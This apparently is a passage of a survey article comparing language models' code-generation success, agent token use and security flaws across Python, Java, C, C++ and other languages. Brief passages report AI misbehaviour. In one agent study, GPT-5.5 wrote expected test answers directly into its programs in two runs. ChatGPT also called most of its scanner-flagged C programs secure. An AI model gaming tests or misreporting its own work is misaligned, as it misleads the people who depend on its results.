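The samples of wrong answers are too small to rank the languages. ChatGPT repaired 24% of them in JavaScript and 5% in C, but the C figure represents a single program. Difficulty had a clearer effect. Of the 25 programs ChatGPT repaired, 16 were for easy problems, although easy problems made up less than a quarter of the sample. More rounds of repair didn't help much. 21 of the 25 programs needed only one round, and when the researchers allowed ten rounds for ten of the programs it had failed to repair, ChatGPT repaired two.

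ChatGPT was better at getting rid of error messages than at producing correct programs. Of roughly 155 programs with compile errors, 115 later compiled and ran without crashing, but only 40 of those passed the tests. Sometimes it described an error correctly and then repeated it, as it did when it used C++ headers in C programs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could help by telling it explicitly that C programs can't use those headers.

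Still, C gained the most from repair, because it had the most compile errors and crashes. Counting programs that passed after ChatGPT repaired a compile error, runtime error or timeout raises the accepted rate for C from about 32% to 40%, for C++ from 45% to 48%, for Python from 50% to 53%, and for Java and JavaScript from 49% to 51%. The gap between C and C++ shrinks from 13 points to 8. An agent that compiles and runs its own code goes through similar rounds of repair without being asked, so single-try results probably make C look worse than it would to someone using an agent. The judge gave ChatGPT some information that a user may not have, such as the expected output of a failed test, but the largest source of C's gains was repairing compile errors, which any compiler reports.

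### Where other early rankings disagree

Two other early studies also used LeetCode, so their results are easy to compare with these. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT 2,033 problems to solve in both Java and Python, which produced 4,066 programs. (Yue Liu led this study, and Zhijie Liu led the one on five languages.) They also used a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023, but set the temperature to 0. Nguyen and Nadi (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, tested Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex at the time. They entered 33 problems by hand in four languages and took the first suggestion each time, which gave them 132 programs.

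| Accepted rates | Java | Python | JavaScript | C++ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhijie Liu and colleagues, older problems | 76% | 75% | 74% | 69% | 47% |
| Zhijie Liu and colleagues, newer problems | 20% | 24% | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| Yue Liu and colleagues | 69% | 66% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nguyen and Nadi | 57% | 42% | 27% | not tested | 39% |

ChatGPT did about equally well in Java and Python in both studies. Yue Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two languages, even with more than 2,000 problems. Python did slightly better on easy problems (89% to 86%) and Java on hard ones (47% to 40%), and the five-language study shows the same pattern on its older problems. Both teams drew on the same website and nearly the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

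The types of error match too. Among the programs with compile or runtime errors, 45 of the 97 in Java had used an invalid position in an array or list, compared with 25 of the 80 in Python. Python had 27 type errors and Java had 6. Results can also depend on the toolchain, meaning the version and settings of the language. One Python program that should have calculated an average of 2.375 produced 2, because it divided two whole numbers with `/` and Python 2 rounds the result down. Python 3, which replaced it, would have given 2.375, so at least one program must have run under the old version. If many did, the Python score is a little too low.

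Copilot's results were quite different from ChatGPT's. Copilot did worst in JavaScript, whereas ChatGPT did about as well in JavaScript as in Java. Copilot scored only three percentage points lower in C than in Python, a difference of one problem out of 33, so the order of those two languages isn't meaningful. The difference between Java and JavaScript is harder to dismiss, because Copilot solved 12 problems in Java that it failed in JavaScript and only two the other way round.

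Copilot's design may be part of the explanation. Nguyen and Nadi describe a problem that involves finding the longest increasing path through a grid of numbers. In Java, JavaScript and Python, Copilot's solution relied on a helper function called `dfs`, but only the Java suggestion included the code for it, so the other two crashed. The Java success was the unexpected result, because Copilot's developers confirmed that it was meant to suggest one function at a time, without helpers. ChatGPT had no such restriction. A third of Copilot's JavaScript programs ended in runtime errors. If missing helpers caused many of these errors, the ranking partly measures how often Copilot included helpers it wasn't designed to suggest.

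The results for C++ differ even more. In *A Comparative Study of Code Generation using ChatGPT 3.5*, Buscemi (2023) had the model attempt 40 tasks ten times in each of ten languages, for 4,000 tries. Only 7.3% of the C++ tries succeeded, the lowest rate, while Julia, a language for scientific computing, had the highest at 81.5%. JavaScript, Python and Ruby averaged 62.8%. Yet a GPT-3.5 model solved 45% of the C++ problems in the LeetCode study, which had a stricter standard for success. Buscemi counted a try as a success if the program ran without an error, and didn't check whether it did what the task required.

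The prompt is a likely reason for the low score in C++. Buscemi told the model to write the code "without importing libraries", because ChatGPT had been using libraries as shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Python program can print its result without importing anything, but a C++ program normally has to include a header first, so a model that followed the instruction literally would write C++ that doesn't compile. The same problem applies to C and Go, and Buscemi reports that ChatGPT also did worse in them than in the other languages. He also used a separate program for each language to extract the code from ChatGPT's replies, and a fault in one of these programs would look like a weakness of ChatGPT in that language.

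The tasks weren't quite the same in every language either. When asked for a simple version of the game Pong, ChatGPT always wrote a game for two human players in Python, but in R, a language for statistics, every version that ran had a computer opponent. Another task was to write code that tries 1,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on a server. ChatGPT refused all ten times in JavaScript on ethical grounds, but only once in Go. A refusal lowers a language's success rate, though it doesn't reflect how well the model can program in that language.

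An ambiguous task can make one language look best by accident. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Code*, Diehl, Nader and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for three scientific programs in nine languages. One prompt asked for the area between −π and 2π/3 for sin(*x*). The researchers wanted the integral, which is −0.5 because area below the axis counts as negative. Most of GPT-4's programs counted all of the area as positive and gave 3.5, which is also a reasonable reading of "area". The researchers marked GPT-4 wrong on this task in every language except C++, where its program calculated both numbers.

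## Whether newer models still solve more problems in Python

Strong models now solve about as many contest problems in C++ and Java as in Python. Weaker models often still do better in Python, and agents usually need the fewest tokens there. Researchers have tested C much less than the other languages, and in the few recent results, models mostly did worse in C.

### The same contest problems in twelve languages

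Ivanova and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent comparisons on parallel tasks. They took problems from LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of Python tasks from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and set them in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and eight other languages. To limit contamination, they used only problems from February to May 2025 for the main results. There were probably 131 of these, because the shares of problems that models solved within ten tries all correspond to whole numbers out of 131. Each model wrote ten programs per problem in each language, and the scores are pass@1 averaged over the ten runs.

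The results have 24 entries for 22 models because the researchers ran each of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models at two settings for how long it reasons before answering. All 22 are open models, which anyone can download and run, and none of them is a model behind ChatGPT.

Only the LeetCode problems had to be converted to the format in which programs read input and print output. A conversion program sorted them by whether they involve single values, a list or a table, then rewrote the examples in their descriptions and all their tests as text. A table, for example, starts with a line giving the number of rows. The prompts for different languages then differ only in the language they name.

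The researchers checked the conversion by comparing their Python scores with the official LiveCodeBench scores. The two differed by about 3 points on average, though Qwen3-8B scored more than 8 points lower in the new version. LiveCodeBench has official scores only for Python, so this check can't show whether the conversion made problems harder in the other languages.

Averaged over the 24 entries, the models solved 48.2% of the problems in Python and about 44% in Java and C++. In most of the other languages, including JavaScript, the mean was between 33% and 39%, and in Scala it was below 29%. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that Python consistently does better than the rest, but the results for individual models are less uniform:

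| Pass@1 (%) | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 71.1 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 43.8 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 10.8 |

The five entries with the highest averages all scored 1 to 2 points higher in C++ than in Python. Their scores varied by about as much from one run to the next, so these models are best described as equally good in both. Twelve of the 24 entries scored higher in C++ or Java than in Python.

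Most of Python's lead in the overall average comes from four models: two Nemotron models from Nvidia and two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, for example, nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 in Python but solved only 2.8% of the problems in Rust. Without these four, the average is 47.2% in Python, 46.3% in Java and 46.1% in C++, so Python's lead over Java and C++ shrinks from about 4 points to 1. JavaScript is still about 7 points behind Python, though the gap varies by model. It was almost zero for GPT-OSS-120B and 17 points for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning.

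The errors followed much the same pattern as ChatGPT's in 2023. Wrong answers were the most common failure in nearly every language, compile errors were more frequent in languages such as C++ and Java than in Python, and many Java and C# programs crashed while reading input. However, the larger models in this test almost never returned an empty program, whereas empty functions caused half of the compile errors in 2023.

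### Possible faults in the test setup

The paper by Ivanova and colleagues contains two different lists of toolchains. The versions mentioned earlier in connection with running conditions come from the main text, but an appendix gives others:

| Language | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | GCC 13 | GCC 14.3 |
| Java | OpenJDK 21 | OpenJDK 8 |
| C# | .NET 8 | Mono 6.12 |
| Python | CPython 3.11 | Python 3.12 |
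| Rust | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Scala | not given | 2.11.8 |

The difference hardly matters for C++, Python and Rust. It could matter for Java, because Java 8 dates from 2014 and rejects ordinary lines such as `var total = 0;`, which became legal in Java 10. Scala 2.11.8 is from 2016. Mono, an older way to run C# programs, lacks the built-in priority queue that .NET has had since 2021. Many contest solutions need a priority queue, which always returns its smallest or largest item first.

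If the appendix is right, some correct programs may have failed only because the toolchain was too old. GPT-OSS-120B's scores are consistent with this. It solved about 70% of the problems in most languages, but only 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the ten programs passed, its scores in both languages rose to 84%, compared with 87% in Python. One would expect this if only some of the model's programs used features that the toolchain lacked. But this is an inference, and the model may simply make more mistakes in C# and Scala. Its Java score also shows no sign of a problem with old versions.

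Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's low JavaScript score is also hard to explain by the model's ability. It scored 6.3% in JavaScript and 28.8% in TypeScript, which is essentially JavaScript with types added. A model that can solve a problem in TypeScript should usually be able to solve it in JavaScript by leaving the types out. On all 1,055 problems in the collection, the scores were 5.7% and 38.7%, so bad luck can't be the reason. The smaller 14B version scored 22.6% in JavaScript.

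A fault in the test harness is therefore likely, though this too is an inference. The appendix lists Node.js as the program for running JavaScript and Deno for TypeScript, and the two have different commands for reading input. Perhaps the model's usual way of reading input in JavaScript didn't work with the harness, or the software that extracted the code from its answers missed some of it. Checking the generated programs would settle which it was. Replacing 6.3% with 28.8% would raise the JavaScript mean by only about one point.

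*DevBench* (2026) contains a similar outlier. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.1% in Python and did well in most other languages, but scored only 9.9% in C#. The paper treats this as a weakness of the model, but a score this far out of line could also come from the harness. Someone would have to read the failed programs to find out.

It is also unclear whether some of the models were trained on the test problems. Ivanova and colleagues list 5 August 2025 as the approximate training cutoff of the GPT-OSS models, which is later than the test problems. But OpenAI released the models that day, so the real cutoff must be earlier, and the training data may well not have included the problems. The paper gives no cutoff for five other models.

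### Newer LeetCode problems

A benchmark published on HackerNoon, a technology site, used 100 LeetCode problems from October 2025 to February 2026. All but one of the five models came out before the oldest of these problems, so they can't have seen the solutions in training. (The exception is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025.) Each model wrote one program per problem in each language, and LeetCode's judge tested it:

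| Accepted rate (%) | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 94 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84 | 93 | 78 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 82 | 77 | 39 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73 | 65 | 65 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 35 |

The averages for Python and Java are almost identical, at 76% and 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores are weak evidence about the languages, because it was the only model that ran without reasoning, and its answers were limited to 4,096 tokens.

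With only 100 problems, a gap has to be large before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The article puts the threshold at about 12 points for Java and Rust, and concludes that no model was significantly worse in Rust than in Python. But GPT-5 mini scored 13 points lower in Rust, which exceeds the article's own threshold of 12.3.

The claim that Elixir is the best language for AI is based on a Tencent test that used different problems for Elixir and Python. In this table, the models were given the same problems in both languages, and four of the five did far worse in Elixir. Gemini 3 Flash did equally well in both, so the problems are not inherently unsolvable in Elixir.

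Python and Java also had about the same scores in *Green AI* (2026), a study of code completion that used the McEval problems. Both were 5 to 6 points ahead of Rust. This is weaker evidence than the LeetCode scores because McEval has a separate set of problems for each language.

### Agents that can run the tests

Most people who program with these models now use agents, so a score for a single unaided try may not describe their experience. Wu and colleagues gave agents 100 problems from LiveCodeBench. Each problem came as a folder with all of its tests, between 2 and 45, and a script to run them. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that only these tests mattered and that it should submit its program once they all passed. An agent had ten minutes and up to 40 turns, where a turn is one message from the model and any commands it runs.

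The first four columns of figures below show the share of problems on which the agent at some point had a program that passed every test. The last three show how many output tokens it used relative to Python, from a regression that compares the languages on the same problem.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Tokens: Java | Tokens: Rust | Tokens: OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
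| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem in all four languages, so the test was too easy to reveal small differences between them, though harder problems might. The problems had also been public for most of a year or longer when GPT-5.5 came out, so some may have been in its training data. And the agents could check their programs against every test before submitting, which LeetCode users can't do. Wu and colleagues looked for agents that had abused this by writing the expected answers into their programs, and found only two cases in 2,000 runs, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem.

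The difference in tokens is clearer, but it doesn't directly determine the difference in cost, because the ratios describe a typical problem and a few hard problems account for much of the total. Dividing all the tokens GPT-5.5 used by the number of problems it solved gives 1,998 tokens per solution in Python and 2,150 in Java, only 8% more. Rust took 32% more than Python, and OCaml 9% more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most tokens per solution in Python, at 6,099, compared with 4,534 in Rust.

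Longer programs explain little of the difference in token use between OCaml and Python. For the three open models, the median program was 272 tokens long in OCaml and 190 in Python, but the median run took 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. To find out what the agents used the other tokens for, Wu and colleagues ran every saved version of each program and classified what the agent did between consecutive versions.

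GPT-5.5 spent more of its steps on repair in OCaml than in Python. Its first program passed all the tests on 90 of the 100 Python problems, while on 27 of the OCaml problems its first program made no progress on the tests. About 10% of its steps in OCaml dealt with confusion over files, build tools or test output, and another 6% fixed bugs. In Python, each of these made up about 1% of its steps.

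Gemma had far greater difficulty in OCaml. Of its failed OCaml versions, 92% didn't compile, so their algorithms were never tested. On one problem it made no progress for 14 rounds and repeatedly saved programs identical to earlier ones. It then identified the error, and the same algorithm passed every test.

The agents also used Python when solving problems in other languages. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones, either for quick calculations or to try out a whole solution. On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns on experiments in Python, and its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests. An agent's success in OCaml may therefore depend partly on its skill in Python.

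Some of the waste occurred in every language. After Gemma had a correct program, it typically produced thousands more tokens, often to tidy the code or make it faster. The typical number ranged from 3,356 in OCaml to 7,312 in Rust, with 3,628 in Python. In 43 of these runs, Gemma never ran the tests, so it had no confirmation that its program passed them all.

### Recent tests of C

C did worst in the 2023 comparison, but Ivanova and colleagues and Wu and colleagues left it out. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust on problems from two Japanese contest sites, AtCoder and AIZU. The models generally did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust.

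C also trailed in the newer test, where programs read their input and print their answer, so LeetCode's demanding C signatures can't be the only reason for C's low score on that site. Time limits are an unlikely cause, because Nogueira and colleagues set them separately for each language, at three times what the slowest human solution needed for its longest test.

However, the models in this test were fairly old or small. The two commercial ones were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Common faults included missing imports, numbers too large for their type, and attempts to access positions outside an array. ChatGPT's programs had these faults in 2023 too. The models solved more problems when the researchers showed them their errors and let them retry up to twice, so the gap for C could be smaller with an agent that runs and corrects its own code.

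One experiment with an agent suggests that it is. In March 2026, Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had Anthropic's coding agent write a small version of Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and did the job 20 times in each of 13 languages. It first wrote four commands and then added four more, with tests after each stage, which makes 40 results per language. For the four languages that also appeared in the 2023 comparison, the averages were:

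| Language | Stages passed | Time | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40 of 40 | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| JavaScript | 40 of 40 | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| Java | 40 of 40 | 115 s | $0.50 | 303 |
| C | 40 of 40 | 156 s | $0.74 | 517 |

The agent never failed in C, but it took twice as long as in Python and cost almost twice as much. Most of C's disadvantage relative to Java came from the second stage, extending the first version, which took 91 seconds in C and 51 in Java. Writing the first version took about 65 seconds in both languages.

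Languages like C and Java may take the agent longer partly because of the extra checks they impose. Endoh also had the agent write Python with complete type annotations and satisfy mypy, a strict type checker. This raised Python's time from 75 to 125 seconds, longer than Java took.

The experiment covers only one small project that needs no outside libraries, and a language that requires configuration files is at a disadvantage when the agent starts from an empty folder. Endoh helps develop Ruby, which came first at 73 seconds and $0.36, and he asks readers to keep that bias in mind. Tests can also miss memory errors, so 40 passes each in C and Python don't guarantee that the programs are equally sound.

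### Repairs to existing software

Contest problems leave out most of what professional programmers do. Repository benchmarks are closer to that work, because they give an agent a real software project and an issue, such as a bug report, and then run the project's tests on the agent's changes. Since the project determines the language, these benchmarks, like McEval, use different problems for each language, and a gap in scores may reflect differences in the problems' difficulty.

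Two benchmarks give opposite results for Rust. In the first results for SWE-bench Multilingual, on the SWE-bench site, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the issues, doing best in Rust and worst in C and C++. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 2,132 issues in eight languages, and models of the same period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did best in Python and poorly in C, Rust and Go. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested on both, the Rust issues in the two collections probably differ in difficulty.

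Small samples add to the uncertainty. Of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Multilingual, only 30 are in C and 12 in C++, according to the SWE-bench leaderboard page. Solving one more C++ issue raises the score for that language by about 8 percentage points.

Language rankings also differ between newer repository tests. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which combined several models with several agent programs, the average share of solved tasks ranged from 12.7% in JavaScript to 37.1% in Java. In *LoLBench* (2026), which has much larger tasks, the best agent completed 32.0% of the Python tasks, but no agent completed more than about 14% in Java, Go, Rust or C/C++.

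The ranking in *LoLBench* also depends on the measure. Agents finished few of the tasks, but *LoLBench* also reports how many of the tests for the new features passed. C and C++ had the highest pass rate, at 48.5%, followed by Rust at 46.3%. Python had 31.7% and Java 6.0%. An agent can therefore get further on average in C++ projects and still finish more of the Python ones.

Python has a consistent lead in *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where models write tests that reproduce reported bugs. It was the only language above the overall average in all 12 combinations of model and method, while Go and C++ were below average in all 12. According to the paper, the low scores for C++ may be partly due to the particular bugs in the collection.

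The language label on a result can also refer to something other than the generated code. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. They passed 27.7% of the tests when the original was in C or C++ and about 38% when it was in Rust or Go. The models could choose the language for their own version, so the lower figure shows that the C and C++ originals were harder to rebuild, not that the models write worse C.

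### The newest models

The latest models solve so many of these tasks that there is little room for large differences between languages. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that tracks scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% in November 2026, which leaves about 10 of the 300 issues unsolved. The page doesn't break the score down by language, however. C and C++ have only 42 issues between them, so if most of the failures were in those two languages, they would still be well behind.

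*Zero2Repo* (2026) set 17 tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from scratch. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex agent, passed every hidden test on 15 of them, including all the Python tasks. On the other two, both in other languages, it passed 99.6% and 96.3% of the tests, so it did slightly better in Python here too.

The most recent comparison for single programs is *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote one program for each of 109 problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and PHP, but again not in C. Ninety-nine of the problems come from LeetCode, and 12 of the 13 models solved more than 90% of those across the seven languages.

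The models made 9,919 attempts, or 1,417 per language, and 9,455 of the programs were correct. Even if all 464 failures were in one language, the models solved at least 67% of the problems in every language. In 2023, ChatGPT solved 50% in its best language. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Rua and colleagues used problems that were already public, and solutions to many of them may have been in the models' training data.

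Rua and colleagues mainly studied how fast the correct programs run, which still depends heavily on the language. On one task, building and taking apart large data structures, the median Python program took about 51 times as long as the median C++ program. The best choice of model also depends on the language. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest LeetCode solutions in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest in the other five languages.

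## Checking the code for security flaws

The newest models solve most contest problems in all the languages researchers have tried, but those problems don't test whether the code is secure. Studies that look for security flaws find larger differences between languages. C has come last in every comparison that included it, and Python has had the best headline figure. Java has ranked anywhere from the middle to last. These rankings depend heavily on which flaws the researchers looked for and which ones their tools could detect.

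### How a security test works

Researchers choose weaknesses, usually from the CWE list. For each one, they write a few scenarios, which are tasks that a programmer could complete safely or unsafely. They have the model complete each scenario many times, discard the programs that aren't valid code, and check the rest for the weakness. The vulnerable share is the share of valid programs in which they find it.

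In one scenario used by Liu and colleagues, a C program has to open a file from a folder called `/safe/`, and the user supplies the file's name. The obvious solution is to add the name to the end of the folder's path. That works for `report.txt`, but `../` at the start of a name means "go up one folder", so the program can end up opening a file outside the safe folder. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22). The prompt doesn't mention it, so the model has to add a check for such names without being asked.

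Static analysis is the usual way to find security flaws because it can check thousands of programs quickly, though it misses some flaws and raises false alarms.

An attack test runs the program and tries to abuse it. For the file scenario, the test could request `../secret.txt` and check whether the program returns that file's contents. If it does, the flaw is real, and the same attack can test programs written in any language. But the program has to run, and the test misses any attack that nobody thought to include. Livshits (2026) makes a similar point in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, that when an automated attacker finds no flaw, this often means only that it didn't reach one.

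Human reviewers can judge what a program is for and whether a flaw matters, but they are slow. They often check only the code that a tool has already flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the flaws the tool missed.

None of the studies discussed here ran attack tests, so their results depend on static analysis and, in some cases, manual review. This is a problem for comparing languages, because a tool may be better at finding flaws in one language than in another. If *p* is the true vulnerable share, *d* the chance that the tool detects a flawed program and *f* the chance that it flags a sound one, then:

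observed share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 20% of a model's programs have security flaws in both Java and Python. In Java, a scanning tool flags 80% of the flawed programs and 10% of the others, which comes to 24% of all the Java programs. In Python, it flags 40% of the flawed programs and 2% of the others, or about 10% of the total. The model's Java programs would appear more than twice as likely to be flawed as its Python programs, although the true rate is the same.

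Differences between real tools can be even larger. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten older models, including GPT-3.5, write C and C++ code for 84 prompts, then ran three tools on the same code. CodeQL found 37 types of weakness, Snyk Code found 10 and CodeShield found 3.

Part of CodeQL's lead may come from counting the same flaw more than once. For every model, its counts for four CWE numbers that concern file paths are identical to one another, and its counts for two that concern unchecked results are nearly identical, probably because a single rule lists each finding under several CWE numbers.

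CodeQL also needs C and C++ programs to compile before it can analyse them, so it misses any flaws in programs that don't. This can make a model that writes a lot of broken C look safer than it is.

### ChatGPT's flaws in C and Python

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 54 scenarios, 25 in C and 29 in Python, with three scenarios for each of 18 types of weakness. For each scenario, they asked for 60 programs and got between 47 and 60 valid ones, which they checked with CodeQL or by hand. The weakness being tested appeared in 724 of the 1,402 valid C programs (51.6%) and 270 of the 1,581 valid Python programs (17.1%).

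The two figures come from mostly different weaknesses. Eighteen of the C scenarios tested for errors with memory or for numbers too large for their type, which ordinary Python code can't contain. Twenty-one of the Python scenarios tested for weaknesses that had no C scenario, such as SQL injection and passwords written into the program. Only five types of weakness had scenarios in both languages:

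| Weakness | C | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input (CWE-20) | 39 of 58 (67%) | 1 of 113 (1%) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 59 of 59 (100%) | 72 of 117 (62%) |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 115 of 115 (100%) | 19 of 56 (34%) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 8 of 53 (15%) | 4 of 108 (4%) |
| Wrong file permissions (CWE-732) | 0 of 117 | 0 of 58 |
| All five | 221 of 402 (55%) | 96 of 452 (21%) |

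On these five, the gap is 34 percentage points, almost the same as the original 35, so memory errors don't explain C's high share in this study. On the 18 scenarios specific to C, the share was slightly lower, at 50%, but it varied widely between scenarios. None of the 170 programs in the scenarios for out-of-bounds reads had an out-of-bounds read, while all 166 programs in the scenarios for missing null checks were missing a null check.

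However, two scenarios for the same weakness can be very different tasks. In the C scenario for unchecked input, the program has to calculate the value of a sale of shares, and a safe one rejects a negative quantity. The Python scenarios for that weakness involve checking web addresses. The 67% and the 1% are weak evidence about the languages, because the model wasn't doing the same task in both.

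The closest match is the path traversal scenario described above, which also exists in Python. All 59 C programs were vulnerable, compared with 25 of the 58 Python programs (43.1%). But the C program takes the file name from the command line, while the Python one is part of a web application built with the Flask library. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Flask setting may have led the model to write safer code. Flask also has a ready-made function for safely serving files from one folder, and standard C has nothing similar. In the other Python path traversal scenario, which involves unpacking an archive, 80% of the programs were vulnerable.

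Small changes to a scenario can matter more than the language. In three of the Python scenarios, ChatGPT had to store a password after hashing it, or scrambling it so that a thief can't easily recover it. In the plainest version, 52 of 53 programs used a hashing method that was too weak. When the scenario also included a line that created a salt, or random data to mix with the password, 3 of 51 programs were vulnerable. When the scenario mentioned bcrypt, a tool designed for hashing passwords, none of the 54 programs were.

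The number of programs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In 26 of the 54 scenarios, either all the valid programs had the flaw or none did. Generating 60 programs in such a scenario adds little to what the first few show. The comparison on shared weaknesses is therefore closer to comparing seven C tasks with eight Python tasks than to comparing 402 C programs with 452 Python programs.

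### How a single rule can decide the result

Liu and colleagues also ran CodeQL on the LeetCode programs that ChatGPT wrote in C, C++ and Java. They used 30 rules for five types of weakness, all involving memory or number sizes. Only four of the rules worked for Java. They didn't scan the Python and JavaScript programs because they found no suitable rules for them.

CodeQL reported 183 vulnerable programs, and 168 of them (91.8%) broke the same rule, which requires a program to check that it received the memory it requested. Without this rule, the total would fall to 15. In the C function shown near the start, which adds one to each number in a list, the line `if (out == NULL) return NULL;` does this check. Python programmers don't need to write it, because Python raises an error itself when memory runs out.

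CodeQL found no flaws in the Java programs, but it was unlikely to find any because it checked them with only four rules, all for integer overflow. It also seems to have missed many errors in C and C++. LeetCode's judge had recorded 105 crashes from invalid positions or oversized numbers, most of them in C, C++ and Java, but CodeQL's rules for such errors flagged only 12 programs.

CodeQL gave very different results for another set of contest programs. In *Navigating (in)security of AI-generated code*, Ambati, Ridley and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Google's Bard in 2023. They asked for up to five solutions in each of C, Java and Python to 133 problems from Google's Code Jam contest. They removed near-duplicates and programs with serious syntax errors, then ran five scanners, including CodeQL. CodeQL reported possible integer overflows in 330 of ChatGPT's 631 C programs and 165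 of its 535 Java programs.

The source of the numbers is a likely reason for the difference. Several of CodeQL's overflow rules check for calculations that use numbers from outside the program. A Code Jam program reads its own input, so its numbers come from outside. A LeetCode function receives its numbers from other code, and CodeQL may treat those numbers as trustworthy. If so, CodeQL could flag a calculation in a Code Jam program but not the same calculation in a LeetCode function.

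With all the scanners combined, the results for ChatGPT were:

| | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs checked | 631 | 535 | 592 |
| Programs with a reported weakness | 631 | 202 | 22 |
| Vulnerable share | 100% | 38% | 4% |

Bard's shares were almost the same, at 100%, 35% and 4%. Ambati and colleagues checked every flagged program by hand and concluded that each had at least one real weakness.

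The 100% for C depends mainly on one warning. DevSkim, a scanner from Microsoft, reported an "inherently dangerous function" in 629 of the 631 programs, and another scanner, Semgrep, reported a similar problem in 629. The function is probably one that reads input, such as `scanf`, which nearly every contest program needs. A test that almost every program fails can't show whether one model writes safer C than another. CodeQL alone flagged 429 of the C programs, or 68%.

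Java's 38% is mostly due to integer overflow. Without that weakness, the scanners would have flagged between 62 and 74 of the Java programs, or 12% to 14%. Python's integers can't overflow, so its programs had one fewer way to fail. Ambati and colleagues also point out that only one of their scanners was made specifically for Python, so Python's 4% may partly reflect a less thorough search.

Ambati and colleagues then asked the chatbots to find flaws in their own code. ChatGPT called 93% of its C programs secure, though the scanners had flagged all of them. Bard called all 244 of its Python programs insecure, while the scanners found a weakness in only 10. This gave Bard a detection rate of 100%, which means little because it also flagged the 234 programs in which the scanners found nothing.

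### The same 200 tasks in four languages

The best comparison using the same tasks in each language comes from Kharma and colleagues, who gave five models from 2024 a set of 200 tasks in Python, Java, C++ and C. Of these tasks, 102 involved a known type of weakness, such as careless handling of files or encryption. The prompts were the original task descriptions, some of which mention security. The one for a file-upload program, for example, requires input validation and secure file handling. The researchers scanned the 1,000 programs in each language with SonarQube, reviewed the vulnerabilities it reported, and compared them with CodeQL's findings.

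| | Python | Java | C++ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, all models | 40 | 69 | 53 | 122 |
| The same without memory errors | 40 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Vulnerabilities, GPT-4o only | 8 | 13 | 7 | 27 |
| Security hotspots, all models | 196 | 237 | 109 | 762 |

C had the most vulnerabilities by far, but 69 of its 122 were memory errors, nearly all from copying data without checking that it would fit. Without the memory errors, C would tie with C++ and do better than Java. In the ChatGPT scenarios, by contrast, C still did much worse than Python even on weaknesses that both languages can have. The models here were newer and the tasks were the same in each language, and either could explain the different result.

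Python had the fewest vulnerabilities but not the fewest per line, because its programs were only about half as long as the others. The count per program is more useful to someone who needs a particular task done, while the count per line is more useful for estimating how many flaws a reviewer will find in a given amount of code.

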